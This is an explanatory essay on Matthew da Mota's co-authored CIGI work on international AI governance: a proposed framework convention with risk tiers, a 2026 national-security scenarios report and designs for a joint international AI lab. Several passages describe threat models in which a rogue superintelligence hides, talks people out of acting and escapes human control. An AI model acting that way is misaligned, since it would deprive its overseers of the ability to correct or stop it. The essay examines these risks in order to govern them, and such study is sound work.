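# Matthew da Mota on international institutions and treaties for frontier AI risk

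## Da Mota's work at CIGI and the proposed framework convention

Matthew da Mota is a Canadian policy researcher who works on the security risks and international governance of artificial intelligence. Da Mota came to the field from literary history. The doctoral thesis, listed under March 2023 in the University of Toronto's *Alumni Thesis Topics (2005–present)*, is about epic, narrative and history in the early modern Iberian world. According to the Queen's University profile page *Matthew da Mota*, the research behind it examined how historical narrative, written evidence and political power are related. At the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, da Mota worked on AI governance and security and held a postdoctoral fellowship, shared with a University of Toronto lab, on how AI affects research and the production of knowledge. Until October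 2025, da Mota was senior research associate and programme manager of CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, which works on the international governance of those risks and is led by Duncan Cass-Beggs, a former head of strategic foresight at the OECD. Da Mota is now research director for emerging technology and national security at the Canadian Shield Institute, a public policy institute.

International institutions are only one part of this output, and da Mota has mostly written about them with others. Writing alone, da Mota, in *Libraries and Research Institutions Will Need Strong AI Governance*, dealt with the places that store and pass on knowledge. In 2026 da Mota, in *What Security Benefits or Risks Should the Government of Canada Consider*, argued that Canada's sovereignty over AI depends less on owning chips and data centres than on setting the terms on which AI enters the country's knowledge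 institutions. That statement proposes no treaty and no international body. The texts that do bear on international governance are these:

- Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty. Da Mota is not an author.
- Da Mota and Cass-Beggs, in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, discuss Canada's AI safety institute, a government-backed body that researches and tests the risks of advanced AI.
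- Da Mota, Hall and Osborne, in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, write about what Canada could do in 2025, when it held the G7 presidency. Canada is a middle power in this field: it has diplomatic influence but no leading AI developer.
- Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Abhiram Reddy published *A Joint International AI Lab* in 2025, on an organisation in which several states would together carry out or control advanced AI research.
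- Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, published in February 2026, report on a workshop that CIGI held with the Canadian government.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The 2026 report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human proficiency in most or all relevant cognitive capabilities, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that vastly exceeds that proficiency. Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A framework convention is a treaty that sets shared aims, principles and procedures and leaves the detailed obligations to later agreements, called protocols, each of which covers one problem.

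### The 2024 proposal

Cass-Beggs and Stephen Clare led the writing of the treaty paper, with Dawn Dimowo and Zaheed Kara. Its credits list Dimowo as the initiative's programme manager, while the credits of another CIGI paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), list da Mota in that post. The clearest link between da Mota and the treaty idea is a footnote in the 2026 report, where Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that the cooperation needed to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence is likely to require a binding agreement, at a minimum between the leading AI powers, and cite the treaty paper as an example. The footnote commits da Mota to the view that a treaty is probably needed, but not to the particular rules and bodies described below.

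Cass-Beggs and colleagues start from three problems that they think no government can solve alone. The first is sharing the benefits of AI. Poorer countries may lack access (37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, against up to 91 percent in Europe), companies have too little reason to produce global public goods such as vaccines or green technology, and much of the income from AI could go to whoever controls the most productive systems. They shrewdly argue that states and firms will more readily promise to redistribute gains before anyone has made them.

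The next problem is catastrophic risk. The paper concentrates on loss of control over AI and its deliberate use as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen or attack infrastructure. It also mentions slower dangers, such as AI systems outcompeting people at their jobs, but sets them aside as less clear-cut.

The last problem they raise is legitimacy. A few people at a handful of companies now decide which AI systems to build, including whether to build ones far beyond human ability, and everyone else bears the consequences.

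The authors reviewed the existing efforts of the UN, the G7, the OECD and the AI safety summits and found that none could detect or stop the development of an unacceptably dangerous system. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), similarly criticizes many initiatives for relying on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. It lists the CIGI paper among the proposals for more concrete measures, along with a plan for developers to pause work together and one for a multinational AGI consortium.

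The convention itself would have few provisions. Its one objective would be beneficial, safe and inclusive AI on behalf of all humanity. Its principles would include that joint action must go far enough to work while infringing on state sovereignty as little as possible, and that governments should prepare for the worst case and stay ready to adapt if it does not come. The signatories would meet as a Conference of the Parties, with procedures for reviewing implementation and settling disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving any further institutions to the protocols so that agreement can be reached quickly.

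They sketch nine possible protocols. Three cover benefits (access to AI, global public goods and income sharing), and four cover risks (public safety, concentration of power, AI "super-persuasion" and military use). The other two would cover decision-making on future AI and a worldwide discussion of AGI and possibly sentient AI. States could negotiate and sign each protocol separately, so a dispute over income sharing would not have to delay an agreement on safety.

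### The safety protocol

The public safety protocol would come first, because the harm could be enormous, because it could come within a few years, and because every society has an interest in avoiding it. Under the draft obligations no state would allow, anywhere it has effective control, an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety. States would also enforce common standards on their own companies and open AI facilities to verification. What a developer may do would depend on the assessed risk of the system:

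| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common global restriction; states regulate as they see fit |
| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which national authorities may issue under global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only a joint international lab may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist |

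Tier-two licences could require third-party safety evaluations and enough cybersecurity to keep determined attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Five bodies, new or adapted from existing ones, would run the scheme. A political council, advised by a scientific commission, would set the thresholds and decide on sanctions. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance, a laboratory would do the tier-three work, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

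The design separates the political question of how much risk society will accept from the technical question of how much risk a given system poses. Other industries offer models for answering the political question. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite the usual requirement that the chance of severe core damage in a nuclear plant stay below one in 10,000 per year.

The technical question is much harder, and the authors admit that the methods for answering it are at a very early stage. Where scientists disagree, they would have regulators collect the reasonable estimates and act on the most conservative. Suppose credible estimates of the yearly chance that some system causes a catastrophe run from one in a million to one in a hundred. Regulators would then use one in a hundred, which is a hundred times the nuclear limit, and a damaged reactor core is a far smaller disaster than the ones this protocol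 is meant to prevent. With disagreement that wide, almost any frontier system would land in the top two tiers. The authors see this as an advantage because it would give developers a reason to improve the science of risk assessment. But the scheme would also be most restrictive in its early years, when governments would be deciding whether to join.

The paper considers two simplified futures. If AI advances slowly and control techniques improve, most regulation stays national, the joint lab has little to do and tier four is empty. If AI advances quickly without reliable control, the licensing system has to stop insiders from building dangerous models and outsiders from getting the computing power to build them, and even the joint lab does not train the most powerful systems it could. The same treaty would work in both cases, which is the main argument for setting it up before anyone knows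 which future is coming.

The authors say a core group of states could start the protocol, though it should eventually apply to everyone. Their next steps are to refine the text with governments and other interested parties, test it against difficult scenarios, fund the missing research, and bring the measures into talks already under way at the UN and the AI safety summits. They want the protocol adopted as soon as possible and improved afterwards, but they set no date and name no state to convene the negotiations.

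### Climate and other precedents

The 1992 UN climate convention shows how the two-step method works. Governments agreed to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below a dangerous level and to meet regularly as a Conference of the Parties, but they accepted no binding targets for cutting emissions. Those came in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which required industrialised countries to bring their emissions about 5 percent below the 1990 level, on average, from 2008 to 2012. A government could join the convention without joining the protocol, as the United States did. In 2015 the Conference of the Parties adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target.

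Kyoto took effect in 2005, thirteen years after the climate convention. That is a discouraging record for an AI treaty meant to prevent dangers that its proponents think possible within a few years. The comparison also fails because a country that cuts its emissions does some good even if its neighbours do not, whereas a single developer outside an AI treaty could in principle cause the catastrophe its members had agreed to prevent. In a note, Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the AI problem is arguably unprecedented, because the margin for error is small, the incentives to break a promise are strong and compliance is hard to verify. They offer climate, nuclear non-proliferation, aviation and finance only as partial models.

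Their other example of a framework convention, the UN convention against transnational organised crime, fits their plan better. The UN General Assembly adopted it in November 2000 together with protocols on human trafficking and migrant smuggling, and added one on firearms the next year. The CIGI plan likewise pairs the convention with an early safety protocol. But an AI protocol will probably meet more resistance, because quite a few governments will defend their AI industry, while few will defend human trafficking in public.

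### The Council of Europe's treaty

A framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began negotiating it in the spring of 2022. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), by the Berlin policy institute GPPi, the talks included observer states from outside Europe, companies and civil society, and non-member countries can join the treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024, after roughly two years of negotiation by GPPi's count.

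The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has little in common with the CIGI proposal apart from its name. Hoxtell (2025), in *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, describes it as the first legally binding treaty to tie AI to human rights, democratic government and the rule of law. It has no licensing system, sets no risk tier above which development must stop, and excludes national defence. Cass-Beggs and colleagues noted that it could apply to the development of frontier models, but that each country can decide how to apply it to the private sector. Since private companies build nearly all frontier models, that choice could determine whether the treaty addresses the risks in the CIGI paper at all.

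Canada signed the treaty in February 2025, but it enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In December 2025, Hoxtell still wrote that the treaty's promise would depend on later steps. The treaty leaves governments much discretion, yet it has involved two years of talks and a wait for ratification, which gives some idea of how long a treaty with inspections and prohibitions might take.

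### Would states agree to it?

The CIGI scheme asks the United States and China to let others inspect the technology in which they compete hardest and, in the upper tiers, to hand it over to a joint lab or give it up. There is good reason to doubt that they will, and anyone who does may prefer to focus diplomacy on existing bodies. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that domestic polarisation could weaken support for any agreement and that geopolitical tension could make AI development more competitive, secretive and tolerant of risk. They also allow for adapting existing bodies instead of founding new ones, though no existing body has the powers they describe.

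Their main reply is that the dangers and benefits are large enough to give states a strong reason to cooperate. They also cite surveys showing that the public is wary of advanced AI, and point out that the United States and China have shown a common interest in keeping autonomous weapons under human oversight and AI out of nuclear systems. Both countries also signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised AI's significant risks and called for international collaboration.

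This reply is weaker than it looks. The surveys polled Americans, so they provide little evidence of pressure on Beijing. The Bletchley Declaration imposes no obligations, and its signatories gave up nothing by signing it. The reply does show that the two powers can acknowledge a shared danger, but not that they would accept inspectors. States with a strong common interest have often failed to agree on a treaty because each feared the other would cheat. In the 2026 report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota instead choose policies for their effect on the risk, without considering whether they are feasible now, because they assume a shock could suddenly change what governments will accept.

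In legal scholarship, Villalobos and Maas (2024) make a more cautious case for the same kind of treaty. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* concludes that a framework convention, though imperfect, may be the most tractable and appropriate option for governing AI internationally. Their condition is that the treaty be a hybrid, with a wide scope but also specific obligations, and means of carrying them out, on the issues where states already converge. Cass-Beggs and Clare both commented on the text.

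*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* describes the ordinary framework convention as a two-step process, in which the first treaty leaves its obligations underspecified and protocols fill them in later. This lets governments begin before they agree on details, and it keeps related problems within a single framework. The weakness is that governments can stop after the first treaty and treat the matter as settled. Firm obligations at the outset guard against that, provided states will agree to them.

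The CIGI plan only partly meets the condition. It pairs a broad convention with a demanding protocol, but the protocol's subject is chosen for its urgency. The plan predicts that agreement on safety will be somewhat easier than on other AI questions. That seems plausible for the tier-two rules, because a government can require outside testing and protection against theft without giving up its own AI programme. The joint lab and the prohibition in tier four would require much more of governments, and there is little convergence on them yet for a treaty to build on.

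## The 2026 scenarios report and its case for binding agreements

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, starts with the futures a government might face by 2030 and works back to the agreements each would need, whereas the 2024 plan started with a treaty text. The report came from a one-day workshop that CIGI held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not reveal who said it, so no official is on record as supporting anything in the text. The report also says that it does not necessarily reflect every participant's views.

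### Five futures out of thirty

The scenarios combine three uncertainties. AI capabilities could stall, level off, keep improving fast, accelerate to AGI or grow exponentially to ASI. People may or may not have reliable control over the systems. The frontier could have many developers, two or one. The workshop examined five of the 30 possible combinations.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota mostly picked extreme futures because these are harder to handle and get less attention. They did not treat AGI as a separate case because they think anyone with one human-level system could run many fast copies of it, so ASI would follow almost at once. They kept two futures in which people control an ASI. They think such control is highly unlikely on short timelines, but some companies and policy makers are counting on it.

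This is a sensible way to look for gaps in a government's plans, but it yields no probabilities. Three of the five futures contain an ASI by design, so that share is not a 60 percent forecast. The report does seem to be right about the neglect of ASI. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security professionals between April and July 2026, who ranked misuse of AI by adversaries as the top threat to US national security, with 72 percent placing it in their top three. Automated disinformation came next. Both dangers already appear in the mildest of the five scenarios. The respondents may be overlooking ASI, or they may have good reasons to worry about nearer threats first.

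| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Cooperation proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: capabilities close to those of 2026, with better control | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states | Some coordination on misuse, and rules on autonomous weapons |
| Precarious Precipice: advanced AI just short of AGI | A sudden jump to ASI, or people losing their role in decisions | Coordinated regulation and joint limits on adoption |
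| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable ASIs | War between the powers that hold them | Arms control |
| Hyperpower: one controllable ASI | Tyranny by whoever controls it | Shared control of the ASI |
| Rogue ASI: one or more that nobody controls | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | A ban on developing uncontrollable ASI |

In the stall, most of the work is national: spreading useful AI, retraining workers and strengthening cyber defences. The precipice is harder, because each country can adopt too little AI and fall behind its rivals, or adopt too much and make its economy and government depend on systems that nobody fully understands. A country that keeps people in charge of its power grid or air defences, for example, may be slower than one that does not, so it can make that choice only if others accept the same limit. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also want common reliability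 standards for critical sectors and a way to monitor research that could lead suddenly to AGI. They add that governments could create this plateau on purpose by banning AGI and ASI worldwide. The ban would be difficult to maintain, but they think such a world could be very prosperous and much less precarious than one held back only by technical obstacles.

In one version of hypercompetition, five companies each control an ASI. In the other, the American and Chinese governments each control one. The two governments might settle into a stable standoff, since neither could attack without risking severe damage in return. The danger is greatest before then, while each side is still guessing how strong the other is. Under hyperpower, the problem is who could restrain the single owner, and one of the report's answers is to divide control among rival military powers.

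The case for a binding agreement depends mostly on the rogue ASI scenario. In it, less careful companies outcompete careful ones, so a ban has to cover every developer. The other scenarios also call for cooperation, but much of it could happen through looser arrangements. The proposals for arms control between ASI powers and for shared control of a single ASI address scenarios that the authors consider improbable.

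### Acting before anyone knows which future is coming

Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a policy "no regrets" if it would help in most or all of the scenarios. Their examples include monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, hardening computer systems and building a shared understanding with rival powers about the risks. A "necessary bet", such as an international agreement that could enforce a moratorium on ASI, matters mainly in one scenario. Governments would normally carry out the no-regrets policies and only keep plans ready for the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may have to implement both as soon as possible, because a breakthrough could leave no time to negotiate, and they describe the costs as relatively modest.

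That understates the difficulty, because the report puts no figure on the costs and some of the bets work against each other. Its list for the stall includes removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while its list for the precipice includes joint international limits on adoption. A government can hardly enact both policies, even if it drafts both. The advice is better suited to measures that take years to prepare and do little harm if nobody needs them, such as inspection methods or a draft treaty.

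The report cites the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as precedents for the sudden shift that could make politically unfeasible proposals acceptable. Governments took steps in those crises that they would have refused shortly before, but mostly at home or with allies. None of the three led rival powers to open a strategic technology to each other's inspectors, which a credible ban on ASI would probably require.

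### The authorisation rule

The most far-reaching recommendation is that nobody should develop AGI or ASI until a legitimate and qualified process has found the global risk tolerable. Scientists would define the capabilities above which a developer needs permission, and would estimate the benefits and risks of each proposed system. Politicians, ideally after consulting citizens, would decide what balance of benefit and risk society accepts. If they accepted a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe and scientists estimated a system's risk at one in 1,000, its developer would have to make the system ten times safer or wait.

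Like the 2024 treaty plan, the rule depends on risk estimates that scientists cannot yet produce. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that the UK's AI safety institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also do not settle who would run the process, and ask only that AGI be "appropriately defined". The definition matters because AI abilities are uneven. A system could be far better than any human at cyberattacks and still fall short of human level on enough other tasks to escape the rule.

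The executive summary attributes this recommendation and several others to the workshop participants, but the authors adopt it as their own and add the explanation of the two thresholds. Some participants who discussed an ASI under sole American control suggested a "new UN" or other new international bodies to govern it. The authors report this idea in an appendix but do not include it in their own summary of policies. The same is true of sanctions on whoever controls an ASI, and of the proposal that simpler AI agents monitor compliance with a machine-readable agreement.

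The appendix also suggests how hard such agreements would be to negotiate. The group that imagined China as the sole holder of an ASI found no benefits in it, and some members called it the worst thing that could happen. Several described the United States as an ally whose values would reduce the danger. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, by contrast, treat control by any single unconstrained actor as a threat. A treaty would need to be closer to their view, since China will not sign one that treats only a Chinese ASI as a problem.

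### Is a five percent chance enough?

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if AGI or ASI had only a five percent chance of arriving within five years, the stakes are so high that it would be irresponsible not to plan for it. The figure is an illustration, not their estimate. The argument justifies planning, since governments rehearse for disasters with much lower odds and a planning team is cheap.

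A five percent chance that ASI arrives within five years does not by itself justify a ban. The chance of a catastrophe must be lower, since ASI could arrive without causing one. If one arrival in five ended in loss of control, the risk over five years would be one percent. That is still alarming, but a government would have to weigh it against the benefits a ban would delay and the possibility that the ban would fail anyway. Secret preparations for a rival's ASI might also make war more likely, because participants thought that the perception of a rival nearing ASI could be enough to provoke a pre-emptive attack. This favours measures that both sides can see.

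The authors also think preventing a rogue ASI is far safer than trying to contain one. A new ASI might hide, then talk people out of acting until it was too strong to stop. Containment could be ruinous even if it worked. Their emergency measures range from isolating or destroying one data centre to shutting down the internet and much of the world's computing. Participants who considered destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses expected this to cause mass starvation.

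This argument is hard to fault if the system is far more intelligent than everyone trying to stop it. But the first AI to escape human control may be much weaker than that. It could make mistakes, and it would depend on hardware that people can switch off. Prevention can also fail if a single developer evades it, possibly without anyone noticing. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want containment plans as a last resort, but the chance that a weaker AI escapes first is a reason to give those plans a higher priority.

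### Nuclear comparisons and verification

Several of the proposals borrow from nuclear history. The leading AI powers would negotiate arms-control agreements that limit the use of AI in key military decisions. In case cooperation falls short, Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal named after mutual assured destruction, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Under this proposal, a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments consider protocols for predictable sabotage and retaliation, so that an attack on a data centre does not grow into a war.

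Nuclear deterrence relies on events that are hard to miss, such as a missile launch, which satellites can detect. A decisive advance in AI might look from outside like ordinary heavy use of a data centre. A rival would have to guess when to act, and could either move after the other side already has ASI or attack a civilian industry for nothing. One workshop participant said that mutual assured destruction needs talks to create the assurance, without which there is only mutual destruction.

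The report cites Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, to show how one failure can turn the public against a whole technology, which gives governments and companies an economic reason to make AI reliable. The example is a good argument for reliability standards. It is a weaker argument against ASI, because the nuclear industry survived the accident and could learn from it, while a rogue ASI might leave no one able to learn from the failure.

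Verification is the hardest part of arms control. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, but an AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy, and the chips that train a forbidden model can also train a permitted one. Workshop participants imagined a state that pretends to destroy its ASI under an agreement but carries on in secret. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call for transparency, monitoring and technical verification, but do not design a system that would catch such a state.

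The most promising thing to track is computing power, because frontier training needs a great many specialised chips and the supply chain for them is concentrated. *International Agreements on AI Safety* collects the main methods:

- Governments could require chip makers to report sales, and cloud companies to identify large customers and report how much computing they use.
- Customs and financial records could reveal where the hardware goes.
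- Satellite and infrared images, together with data on electricity use, could expose undeclared data centres.
- Inspectors could make routine visits, or demand access when another state suspects cheating, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.
- Chips could carry devices that report their location or detect unauthorised clusters, though this needs more research and might mean replacing or modifying chips already in use.

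The review ranks customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally hardware in the chips. This order is discouraging because a treaty would need the two least feasible methods to find out what the chips are computing. Customs records only show who has chips, and satellites only show where they may be running.

### A treaty with a compute threshold

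*International Agreements on AI Safety* also proposes its own treaty, based on what governments can measure. It would apply to every model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold. They or other public bodies would test the models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. Accredited auditors could check each company's security and safety management. The treaty would need to include both the United States and China, and would ideally cover military models too.

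This treaty would allow supervised development unless the institutes object, whereas Cass-Beggs and da Mota would prohibit AGI and ASI until someone authorises them. The treaty is easier to apply, because a regulator can estimate computation before training starts, while some capabilities become apparent only afterwards. But computation is a rough guide to danger, and earlier proposals for international agreements set thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Better algorithms also reduce the computation a given model needs. If efficiency doubled every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 3 × 10²³ after five years to cover the same model. The treaty would therefore let the institutes revise the threshold and add other measures.

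The two ideas could work together, with a compute threshold determining which projects get inspected and an authorisation rule determining which may proceed. Both depend on evaluations that are not yet reliable. The treaty proposal is also unclear about what happens when the evidence is mixed. It calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable. A developer with a promising model and inconclusive test results would surely favour the second reading, under which it would not have to pause.

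### The scenarios and the events of 2026

In the Precarious Precipice scenario, AI agents in 2030 complete tasks on their own that take an expert hours or days, in fields such as coding. AI already does work of this kind. In a comment on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Shantanu Jain of OpenAI described superhuman feats of software engineering and breakthroughs in frontier mathematics. The letter's signatories, who work at frontier AI companies, write that the leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research. In the report, that step can turn fast progress into AGI and then ASI. Progress could still run into the bottlenecks the scenario assumes, but an AI stall like the one in the first scenario would have to begin almost immediately.

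The scenario may have been too optimistic about control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined fast progress with much better reliability because they expected systems below AGI to be easier to control. The signatories see a real risk that capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control them. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* in September 2026 that frontier models increasingly show the potential to go rogue. Fast progress with poor control is one of the 25 combinations the workshop did not examine.

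The scenarios report's expectation of sudden political shifts has held up rather well, at least inside the industry. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter published on 28 July with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later reached 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, so that it can be slowed. They do not ask for a treaty or a ban.

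Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pointed out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants the race stopped altogether and finds 14 days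 hopelessly inadequate.

None of this amounts to the agreement that Cass-Beggs and da Mota have in mind. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He would coordinate with China on safety but keep export controls. China seems unlikely to accept inspectors on those terms. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. American legislation has largely stalled, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could change when the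 Democrats take control of Congress in January.

Amodei welcomes the steps the White House has taken to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline fits the report's list of no-regrets measures, which includes incident monitoring and coordinated emergency response, and neither government would have to let anyone into its data centres to use it.

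## A joint international AI lab

The most ambitious institution in da Mota's co-authored work is a laboratory that several states would run together. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) study how to design one in case countries become willing to cooperate that closely on AI safety and security. According to a summary on the trade news site PYMNTS, the paper covers why states might want such a lab, what it would do, and how it would handle governance, security and emergencies.

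One alternative to the joint lab is an "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country would concentrate its AI development in a national programme. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called for something similar in 2024. It also cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights without government help. That is a good reason to involve governments, but it supports a national project at least as well as a joint one. A national project would have a simpler chain of command and fewer foreigners on site. Its main drawback is that rivals might attack before it succeeded.

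Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy look to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest pathogens under the strictest containment, for working practices. They also consider how to keep research secrets from leaking and how the lab would recognise and respond to a global threat from advanced AI. Biosafety laboratories are a useful model for containment but less useful for ownership, since most are not shared between countries and a virus sample is not expected to make its owner the world's leading economy. Advanced AI might do so, and the members of a joint lab would have to agree on who controls it.

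### Checks backed by armies

Cass-Beggs and da Mota give their reason for joint control in a footnote to the 2026 scenarios report. If a single controllable ASI is coming, they would favour development by whichever company, government or organisation can best resist takeover by one faction, and they argue that this might be an international body.

A court can order a president to stop, but it depends on others to enforce the order. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that even well-established democracies might not withstand a faction that controlled both an ASI and the country's armed forces, because such a faction could subdue any opposition. The only sufficiently robust checks may be those "grounded in real divisions of hard power". An organisation whose members included rival military superpowers would have such a division, since each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to take the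 ASI for itself. They therefore argue that international control might protect even the citizens of established democracies better than national control would.

Suppose three military powers, A, B and C, run the lab, and its main data centre is in A. A's president sends soldiers to the site, expels the foreign staff and orders the engineers to make the ASI serve A alone. If the lab belonged to A, only A's own institutions could stop the president, and the army has already taken the president's side. Because the lab is jointly run, B and C lose contact with their staff and quickly realise what has happened. They can cut off trade and chip supplies, disable or bomb the data centre, and threaten A itself. A president who expects B and C to respond this way before the ASI is ready to defend A has little reason to attempt the seizure.

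The threat has to be very reliable, though, because the prize is so large. If the president thinks ruling the world would be nine times as good as a failed takeover would be bad, the gamble looks worthwhile unless B and C have more than a 90 percent chance of stopping it.

This is harder if, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota suppose elsewhere in the scenarios report, anyone who controls an ASI is effectively omnipotent over anyone who does not. Retaliation would then stop being a threat once A alone controlled the ASI, so B and C would have to act in the short time before that. The lab could give them more time by spreading the hardware across the members' territories and giving each member a way to shut the system down. Some workshop participants suggested decentralising control across physical infrastructure in the scenario where the United States alone has an ASI. The weights would need similar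 protection, because a complete copy would let A continue on its own chips.

B might also join A in return for a share of the ASI, and the two would then have only C to overcome. Or the leaders of all three might agree to use it against their own populations, with no rival army left to oppose them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recognise the problem and say the body must be designed so that a small faction, even an international one, cannot capture it. But military rivalry does much less to protect citizens from their own governments than to protect governments from one another.

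A patient member could avoid using soldiers by having its engineers copy the weights or train a hidden loyalty into the system. B and C would then have no obvious moment to retaliate. They might also retaliate by mistake, since a power cut at the data centre could look like the start of a seizure.

All of this assumes that people can control an ASI, which both authors doubt. The footnote concerns who should hold a controllable ASI if someone builds one, and is not an argument for building one.

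### Members, research and access

Other proposals for joint labs show how the design choices conflict. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a joint project devoted to safety research and notes that participants with access to advanced models could copy the weights, imitate a model by collecting its outputs, or learn how to build their own. Restricting membership is one remedy, but the check in Cass-Beggs and da Mota's footnote only works if rival military powers are members, and security concerns would exclude those countries first.

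The lab could instead limit what each researcher sees. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests dividing up information, controlling access to models and reviewing research internally. People who design safety tests can often query a model through an interface without holding its weights. Those who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but they may not need the newest and most sensitive system. These precautions suit a safety institute quite well, but would be harder to maintain in a lab that trains frontier models, because some of its staff must know how to build them.

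A lab confined to safety research has a different problem because it may draw researchers away from the companies that build frontier systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes dual appointments or advisory roles, so that company researchers could take part without leaving their jobs.

Proposals also differ on what should happen to private developers:

- Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, could broker researchers' access to companies' models and compare their safety, bias and robustness. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have promised some access voluntarily, but Chatham House is unsure how much this means without binding rules.
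- The 2024 treaty plan by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would leave companies most of their work but reserve the riskiest permitted systems for the joint lab.
- Cass-Beggs and da Mota, responding to the scenario in which several companies hold ASIs, recommend that governments bring AI companies under democratic state control before the companies become powerful enough to control governments.

The brokering role is the easiest to set up and could begin while states argue about the rest. But it would leave the companies in charge of what they build, so it would do nothing about the takeover problem.

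The members would also have to decide who may use the finished models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers limiting use to licensed organisations, which would need extremely strong security against theft and protections against misuse. The lab might publish a model's weights once the risks seemed low enough, perhaps after more capable systems had overtaken that model. Publication is irreversible, so the members would want to be confident about the risk first.

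CERN gives every member one vote, however much it pays. That works for particle physics, where losing a vote does not threaten a country's survival. A superpower would probably demand a veto over an AI lab. Vetoes usually slow an organisation down. That could be useful here if training a dangerous system required unanimous agreement and any one member could order a pause.

### The proposal for a US-China lab

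Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that a race for decisive military technology could lead to war, because a country that falls behind may attack the leader while it still can. They reject disarmament on the model of New START, the treaty in which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals. Building fewer missiles frees money for housing or health care, they argue, but giving up frontier AI also means giving up the medicines, inventions and wealth it might have produced.

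Goldstein and Salib's solution relies on AI models being software. If the leading country gives its rival a copy of its model, the rival catches up at once and the leader keeps the original. But a promise to share would not be credible, because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to run the world's best AI lab together, so that each knows it has access to the most advanced models.

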